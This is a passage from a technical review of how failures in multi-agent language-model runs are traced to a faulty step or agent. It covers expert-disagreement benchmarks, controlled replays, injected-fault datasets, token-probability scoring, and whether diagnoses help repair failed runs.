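In the main tests, Luo and colleagues compared the method with ten others, including DCFA, on Who&When and on LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 runs with an average of 156 steps. With both DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, it found the right step more often than the best alternative, by 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points, and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens. The accuracy gain is small, and the 95% intervals for the lead on LongRCA have lower bounds of less than half a percentage point. The much larger reduction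 in tokens makes the method attractive to a developer with thousands of failed runs to examine.

### When experts choose different steps

All these accuracy scores treat the human label as the only right answer. MP-Bench, published in March 2026 by In and colleagues, instead keeps the separate opinions of three freelancers with at least five years' experience in AI. Its 289 runs come from the same sources as Who&When, with 169 from Magentic-One and 120 from Captain-Agent's teams. The freelancers independently reviewed every step, and for each faulty one they explained the problem and what the agent should have done. The work took about 346 hours in total.

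Of the steps that at least one of the three experts marked as faulty, all three marked only 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and just one marked 56.1%. So if one expert marked a step, the chance that a given colleague also marked it was about 48%.

These percentages leave out the steps that all three experts considered sound, so agreement across whole traces was higher. The annotators' task was also broader than in Who&When. They had to judge whether each action was correct and mark every repetition of a mistake, even though many incorrect actions may not have affected the result. Some of the disagreement may therefore concern mistakes that no one would have called decisive. The overall disagreement is still large enough to cast doubt on any benchmark with one label per run.

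To test models against the ranking by expert agreement, In and colleagues have a language model read each trace three times and rank the steps by how often it names them. They then compare the two rankings with a score called normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, which gives most weight to the top of the list. If $r_i$ experts marked the step that the model put in place $i$, a standard version for the first $K$ places is

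$$\text{DCG@}K = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{2^{r_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{nDCG@}K = \frac{\text{DCG@}K}{\text{DCG@}K \text{ of the ideal ranking}}.$$

A perfect ranking has an nDCG of 1. Suppose that all three experts marked the searcher's step in the revenue run, two marked the analyst's and one marked the writer's. The ideal ranking has a DCG of $7 + 3/1.585 + 1/2$, or 9.39. A model that ranked the three steps in reverse order would have a DCG of 6.39 and an nDCG of 0.68, whereas under Who&When's rules its top choice would be marked wrong, with no partial credit.

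The models, all from 2025, produced these scores for the first five places:

| Model | Magentic-One runs | Captain-Agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| o3-mini | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Combining different models helped more than asking one model repeatedly. On the Magentic-One runs, one reading each by GPT-4.1, GPT-oss-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.50, while three readings by Sonnet alone scored 0.44 and ten scored 0.48. A developer running three readings should therefore use a different model for each and start with the steps that more than one model identifies.

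All the models beat the random ranking. In and colleagues conclude that models did poorly on Who&When because it accepts only one right answer, not because they lack ability, but the scores aren't enough to establish this. An nDCG of 0.44 doesn't mean a model is right 44% of the time, because the measure gives credit for several steps and for imperfect orderings. A random ranking also scores 0.13 on the Magentic-One runs, while a random guess finds the single labelled step in Who&When's long traces only 4% of the time.

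Much of the earlier failure on Who&When must have come from the models. Between GPT-4o's tests and those of the 2026 models, the best step-by-step scores roughly doubled on short traces and more than quadrupled on long ones, even though the labels didn't change.

But measured accuracy also depends on the labels. *DeFA* also tested its three models on 300 runs from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark built by inserting known errors. Reading the whole trace at once, the models found the right step in 68% to 72% of those runs, compared with 15% to 18% on the original Who&When. *BLADE* (2026) reports an average of 52.0% for the same method across five sets of runs, some with natural failures and others with inserted ones.

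Inserted errors leave less doubt about the right label, but they may be easier to notice than natural ones, and some runs in Who&When Pro still have several acceptable answers. One could test In and colleagues' claim directly by grading one model's top choice for each MP-Bench run twice, once against a single agreed label and once against every step that an expert marked. The difference between the two scores would show how much of the low score comes from requiring one answer.

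## Finding the faulty step by rerunning the system

A model that reads a trace can only predict what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. A developer can test that prediction through replay, which means restarting the recorded run from a chosen step, with or without a change, and seeing how it ends.

### Corrected replays and controls

Suppose the revenue pipeline has to compare a dozen companies. One run takes 60 steps and produces a wrong report, and the developer suspects step 18, where the searcher fetched a figure for the wrong year. To test this, the developer follows six steps:

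1. Restore the files, the databases and each agent's history to their state just before step 18.
2. Replace the searcher's action with a correct one.
3. Let the agents continue as they normally would.
4. Grade the final report.
5. Repeat the replay, because agents behave differently from run to run.
6. Run the same number of replays with the original step 18 left in place, as a control.

Say that 14 of 20 corrected replays succeed, compared with 1 of 20 controls. The estimated effect of the correction is

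$$\hat E = \hat p_1 - \hat p_0 = \frac{14}{20} - \frac{1}{20} = 0.65,$$

and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{20} + \frac{\hat p_0(1-\hat p_0)}{20}} = 0.113.$$

This gives an effect of 65 percentage points with a 95% interval from 43 to 87. The formula for that interval is unreliable when one group has only a single success. Newcombe's method, which handles small samples better, gives 36 to 81. If the correction made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about four times in 100,000, which is strong evidence that the correction has an effect, though the size of that effect is uncertain.

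Without the controls, 14 successes out of 20 would be weak evidence of an effect. The original failure may have been bad luck, in which case the pipeline would usually succeed from step 18 onwards anyway. If 12 of the 20 controls had succeeded, the effect would be only 10 percentage points, with an interval from −19 to +39.

Controls matter even more when a method tries many corrections. *CausalFlow* (2026) generates several replacements for a step and counts the step as responsible if any of them turns failure into success. If unmodified replays succeed 20% of the time, three useless replacements will make a harmless step look responsible 49% of the time.

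In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built controls into a benchmark for models that diagnose failures. The model under test reads a failed run, then names a step and one replacement action. The original agent continues the run five times from the replacement and, as a control, five times from its own action at that step. The score is the difference between the two success rates. The 62 failed runs averaged 66 steps and came from a simulated online shop, where agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock.

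The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points, and there were five runs that no model could repair. GPT-6 Astra came 8th and Claude Fable 5.1 came 12th, but the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. None of the differences between models remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence that any model is better than another.

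This kind of scoring also exposes shortcuts. Canale and Soulis cite a study in which always naming the last step as the decisive one was right 67% to 96% of the time on existing tests, but close to chance on failures where replay could confirm the decisive step. In their own benchmark, forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

### What can spoil a replay

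A replay's reliability depends on how accurately the original state is restored. Restoring an agent's message history doesn't undo actions such as sending an email or cancelling an order, and a web page may have changed since the original run. Canale and Soulis avoid the problem with a simulated shop whose entire state fits in one data structure. Before each test, their software repeats every recorded action and checks that every result matches byte for byte. Few real systems allow this. *DoVer*, which tests suspected causes by intervening and rerunning, reports that adding checkpoints to existing agent frameworks took considerable engineering work.

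Tools and models can also change between the original run and the replay. If the provider has replaced the searcher's model since the failure, the replay tests a different searcher. The controls may then start to succeed where the original run failed, which gives some warning of the change.

A correction can also leak the answer. "Fetch the 2024 figure" repairs the search, but "the growth rate is 10%" would fix the report if given at almost any step, so almost every step would look decisive. ReplayRCA limits leaks by allowing only one replacement action and deleting free text from it, so the diagnosing model cannot pass a plan to the agent. Shah's method supplies no correction and has the agent redo the decision. That prevents leaks, but it can miss a mistake the agent makes every time. A searcher that always confuses financial and calendar years will fetch the wrong figure again, and its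 step will appear to have no effect.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes a reporting standard. Anyone who claims that something in an agent's history caused its behaviour should continue the same agent from the same restored state, changing only that part of the history.

The usual reason for skipping such tests is cost. A replay from step $t$ has to run all the remaining steps. With $k$ corrected replays and $k$ controls for every step of a run of length $T$, the total is

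$$2k\,(T + (T-1) + \cdots + 1) = k\,T(T+1)$$

agent steps. For 60 steps and 20 replays of each kind, that is 73,200, as many as 1,220 complete runs. A run twice as long would cost about four times as much.

### Choosing which steps to replay

Reading the trace first makes replay more practical by reducing the number of steps to test. Liao and colleagues' method, for example, narrows the search to at most four steps, which a developer could then replay. If the four steps lie halfway through the run on average, the test takes about 4,800 agent steps, or 80 complete runs. However, the real cause may not be among the steps selected. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which looks for failures in how agents manage the information they read, uses replay only for cases that the traces leave in doubt.

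Binary search can narrow the range without a list of suspected steps. The developer restarts the unmodified run from the middle. If it usually succeeds from there, the error occurred later, and if it usually fails, the error occurred earlier. Six such tests are enough to find the faulty step among 60.

This works if the chance of success falls once and stays low. But suppose that it changes as follows:

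| Event | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start of the run | 90% |
| Step 15: the planner gives an ambiguous instruction | 30% |
| Step 35: the searcher asks what the planner meant | 80% |
| Step 50: the searcher fetches the wrong year | 2% |

The wrong year at step 50 caused the run to fail, but the search misses it. Runs restarted from step 30 usually fail, so the search moves to the first half and ends at step 15, where the original run made a mistake but later recovered.

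Binary search also misleads when an agent repeats its mistake on every attempt. Restarting from before the mistake then fails as often as restarting after it, so the search ends at the beginning of the run. Most failures in ReplayRCA are of this kind, because Canale and Soulis kept only runs that rarely recovered by themselves. When the agents restarted before their first irreversible action, they succeeded 3.5% of the time on average. A developer has to supply a correction for such failures.

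### Labels from replays and injected faults

Replay can also produce labelled failures for training a model to find faults, which saves the hours of expert work needed for a benchmark such as Who&When. Fault injection produces labels with less effort. The researcher corrupts one step of a successful run and lets the run continue. If it then fails, the researcher already knows that the corrupted step is the cause.

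Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used both sources in *AgenTracer*, collecting runs from six agent systems on programming, mathematics and general research tasks. For each failed run, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, was given the correct answer and proposed a small correction at every step in turn. The label was the earliest step whose correction made the run succeed. For successful runs, the same model suggested specific errors to introduce, such as changing a function to return a duplicated value. Together, the two sources gave 2,476 labelled runs.

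The published algorithm replays each correction once, without a control, so it can label a step that comes before the real mistake. Suppose the real mistake is at the tenth step and an unmodified replay succeeds 5% of the time. The algorithm first tries correcting nine harmless steps, and there is a 37% chance that at least one of those corrections appears to rescue the run. Showing the model the correct answer adds to the problem, even though it was instructed not to give away the full solution. Injected faults need controls too. If a system succeeds on 80% of its attempts at a task, one harmless change in five will seem to have caused a failure.

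### A small model trained to find faults

Zhang, Wang and colleagues used these labels to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. For each failed run, the model gave several answers, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. If the labelled step is $t^*$ and the model answers $\hat t$, the reward is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\hat t - t^*)^2}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\text{right agent}],$$

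where the bracket is 1 or 0. An answer that the software can't read earns nothing. The exponential gives full credit for the exact step, 61% for a miss by one step and 14% for a miss by two, so the model can learn from near misses.

The researchers tested the resulting model, AgenTracer-8B, on Who&When by giving each model the whole trace at once. In each cell, the first figure is the accuracy when the model also saw the correct answer to the task, and the second is the accuracy without it.

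| Model | Agent, short traces | Agent, long traces | Step, short traces | Step, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer-8B | 69.6% / 63.7% | 69.1% / 63.8% | 42.9% / 37.3% | 20.7% / 20.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.9% / 51.1% | 56.9% / 50.0% | 40.7% / 38.8% | 17.2% / 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.7% / 65.1% | 56.9% / 53.4% | 31.3% / 29.5% | 13.3% / 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.1% / 57.1% | 51.7% / 51.7% | 29.5% / 25.9% | 9.7% / 6.9% |
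| Qwen3-8B before training | 58.7% / 60.3% | 42.1% / 39.5% | 4.0% / 5.6% | 1.7% / 3.5% |

Training greatly improved Qwen3-8B, which had almost never found the right step before. The trained model's lead over the best large model is much less certain. On the 58 long traces, AgenTracer-8B found the right step in 12 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 10 or 11. On short traces, Claude was slightly ahead when the models weren't given the correct answer. In the version presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues claim a lead of up to 18.18% over large commercial models on Who&When. In the 2025 results, the largest lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is 17.4 points, and it is for finding the faulty agent, not the faulty step.

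Zheng and colleagues showed that commercial models have since performed better without special training. A small model that runs on the developer's own hardware can still be cheaper for thousands of traces.

### Whether injected faults resemble natural ones

*Aegis* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger dataset that relies on injection alone. The dataset starts from tasks that six agent systems could solve with the model's randomness set to zero. To produce one of MAST's 14 failure types, a second model then altered what an agent read or replaced what it wrote. The 9,533 runs that failed contain 24,843 injected errors. The labels identify the faulty agents and the types of error, but not the faulty step.

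Injecting errors caused a failure in 76.5% of attempts on a system in which agents debate, but in only 34.1% on DyLAN, which changes the connections between its agents as it works. The dataset keeps only the attempts that caused a failure, so it leaves out the errors that these systems tolerated.

Kong and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that their injected failures are realistic. Three experts classified 100 of the runs without seeing the labels, and their agreement with the labels (a kappa of 0.81) was nearly as high as their agreement with each other (0.85). This confirms that the labels describe the injected errors well, but not that agents make such errors on their own. The researchers also converted each run's text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. By this measure, the average Aegis run was about as far from a real dataset (0.52) as two real datasets were from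 each other (0.49). The measure reflects the subject and style of the whole conversation, so a single wrong figure would hardly change it.

A better test is how well training carries over to natural failures. The table gives F1 scores for naming the faulty agents. F1 combines the share of named agents that were at fault with the share of faulty agents that the model named.

| Model | Aegis: untrained | Aegis: trained on labels | Aegis: reinforcement learning | Who&When: untrained | Who&When: trained on labels | Who&When: reinforcement learning |
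|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.6 | 60.0 | 35.4 | 40.9 | 43.5 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.8 | 76.5 | 49.7 | 49.9 | 51.1 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.3 | 64.8 | 45.9 | 27.8 | 45.5 | 50.9 |

Training Qwen2.5-14B to reproduce the labels raised its score by 41 points on Aegis's injected errors but by only about one point on Who&When's natural ones, so most of what it learned was specific to Aegis. Reinforcement learning brought smaller gains on Aegis but larger ones on Who&When, so models can learn something general from injected errors. Kong and colleagues also found that after two passes through the data, scores kept rising on Aegis but began to fall on Who&When, which they attributed to the style of the synthetic runs.

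Injected and natural failures differ in how many agents are at fault. In MacNet, one of the six systems, the injections targeted an average of 3.6 out of four agents, so a model that blamed every agent would usually be nearly right. Natural failures may also involve several agents, but often because one agent's mistake misled the others. Injected errors also seem easier to find. This may be why the models in *DeFA*'s tests did much better on Who&When Pro, whose 12,326 labels come from single injected errors, than on the original Who&When.

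In et al. doubt that automated labels are reliable at all for such complicated records. That doubt is too broad, because the origin of injected errors is certain. It is unclear whether a model that finds injected errors will also find natural ones, but a developer can check by testing it on a few dozen natural failures labeled by humans.

### Scoring each step without labels

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, need neither labels nor replays. Developers usually train a language model on text first and then use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks. Oh and colleagues compare the two versions. If the trained model is more likely than the earlier one to write a certain word, training has presumably encouraged that choice. They call the resulting score progress advantage:

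$$A(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{earlier}}(a \mid s)}.$$

Here $a$ is the next token, $s$ is everything before it, and the two $\pi$ terms are the two models' probabilities for the token. The constant $\beta$ doesn't affect the ranking. A token whose probability rises from 10% to 30% during training gets a positive score ($\log 3 = 1.10$), and one that falls from 8% to 2% gets a negative score ($-1.39$).

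The method combines the token scores within each step, for example by averaging them, and identifies the step with the lowest result as the faulty one. The running total of the step scores also drops most steeply there. If the planner, searcher, analyst and writer in the revenue run scored 0.3, −0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, the total would fall from 0.3 to −0.3 at the searcher's step. Each of the two models needs to process the trace only once, and neither has to be the model that produced it.

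Oh and colleagues report that, on Who&When, the method rivalled AgenTracer-8B at finding the faulty step in long traces, where AgenTracer-8B was right about 21% of the time. They don't make the same claim for short traces. Matching a specially trained model without any labels is useful, but the accuracy is still low. The researchers also chose the way of combining token scores that worked best for each task, which makes the method look better than it is. They cut traces to the last 16,384 tokens, so the method can't identify errors in the earliest steps of longer traces.

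The theory behind the score is exact only for a model that has perfectly learned what its training rewarded. Public models come from general training, with rewards that may have had little to do with checking company accounts. Both versions of the model can treat a search for the wrong year as an ordinary action, and then the score is unlikely to drop. Progress advantage is therefore better suited to choosing which steps to replay than to giving a final verdict.

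### Whether finding the fault helps to repair it

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested whether AgenTracer-8B's diagnoses were useful by giving failed systems the model's explanation of the failure and letting them try again, for three rounds. They tested MaAS, OWL Workforce and MetaGPT on general, programming and mathematics tasks. The gains ranged from 4.8% for OWL on general tasks to 14.2% for MaAS on mathematics. Two older feedback methods, Self-Refine and CRITIC, did worse even though they ran on the larger GPT-4.1, and CRITIC lowered MaAS's accuracy on general tasks by up to 5.5%.

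Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe no comparison with a plain retry, which could produce a large gain by itself. For example, a system that solves 70% of its tasks would reach 81.6% after three rounds of retries without feedback, a gain of 11.6 points, if it kept its successes and each round fixed 15% of the remaining failures. CRITIC's losses suggest that the experiment didn't retry only failed tasks, since doing so can't lower accuracy. The results for the two older methods show that bad feedback doesn't produce the same gains, but not how much of AgenTracer's gain came from naming the right step.

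According to Canale and Soulis, none of the earlier replay methods they reviewed, including AgenTracer and CausalFlow, compared its repairs with a replay of the agent's own action at the same step. Their benchmark makes this comparison, so its top score of 51.3 points is the best evidence here that a good diagnosis helps. But the comparison doesn't hold token use equal, since a diagnosing model could use up to 64,000 tokens on one run. The benchmark also uses failures that rarely recover, which puts plain retries at a disadvantage. At a recovery rate of 3.5% per attempt, fixing half of the runs would take at least 20 retries per run.

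How well plain retries work depends on the failures. Canale and Soulis cite another dataset in which unguided reruns repaired 6.9% of them. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that very small models tend to repeat an action after seeing it fail. The probability of the failed action, among a fixed set of options, rose from 6% to 54%. Telling the models not to repeat it didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt and starting over led to even more repetition, because it restored the situation that had produced the mistake. The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently, but the result is a reason to be wary of feedback that mainly quotes the error.

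*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) has a better design for separating the effect of the diagnosis from the effect of retrying. It studies agents that act by writing programs, and gives every method the same model, task and number of retries. One control group retries without feedback. Another gets feedback from a different failure, preferably on the same task but with a different cause. If the wrong feedback helps as much as the right feedback, the diagnosis contributed nothing. Token use is still not quite equal across methods, because producing and reading the feedback takes tokens too.

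A model can explain failures well and still be poor at preventing them. In a second part of ReplayRCA, models watched runs as they happened and could replace one action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol, among the best at diagnosing finished runs, was the weakest of the five supervisors. It scored 14.5 points lower than it had on the same runs after they had finished.

Repairing one run also leaves the system unchanged, so the next run can fail in the same way. *DAAF* (2026) therefore attributes failures to parts of the system that a developer can edit, and measures how changing them affects the results of whole tasks. In the revenue pipeline, a developer would change the searcher's instructions and run the pipeline on many companies.

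Whether a diagnosis is worth its cost depends on how often a plain retry works. Suppose diagnosing a failure costs as much as two runs, and a guided retry then succeeds 40% of the time. The developer could make three plain retries for the same money. If each succeeds 15% of the time, at least one will succeed in 39% of cases, so the diagnosis gains almost nothing. If each succeeds only 3.5% of the time, at least one will succeed in 10% of cases, compared with 40% for the guided retry.
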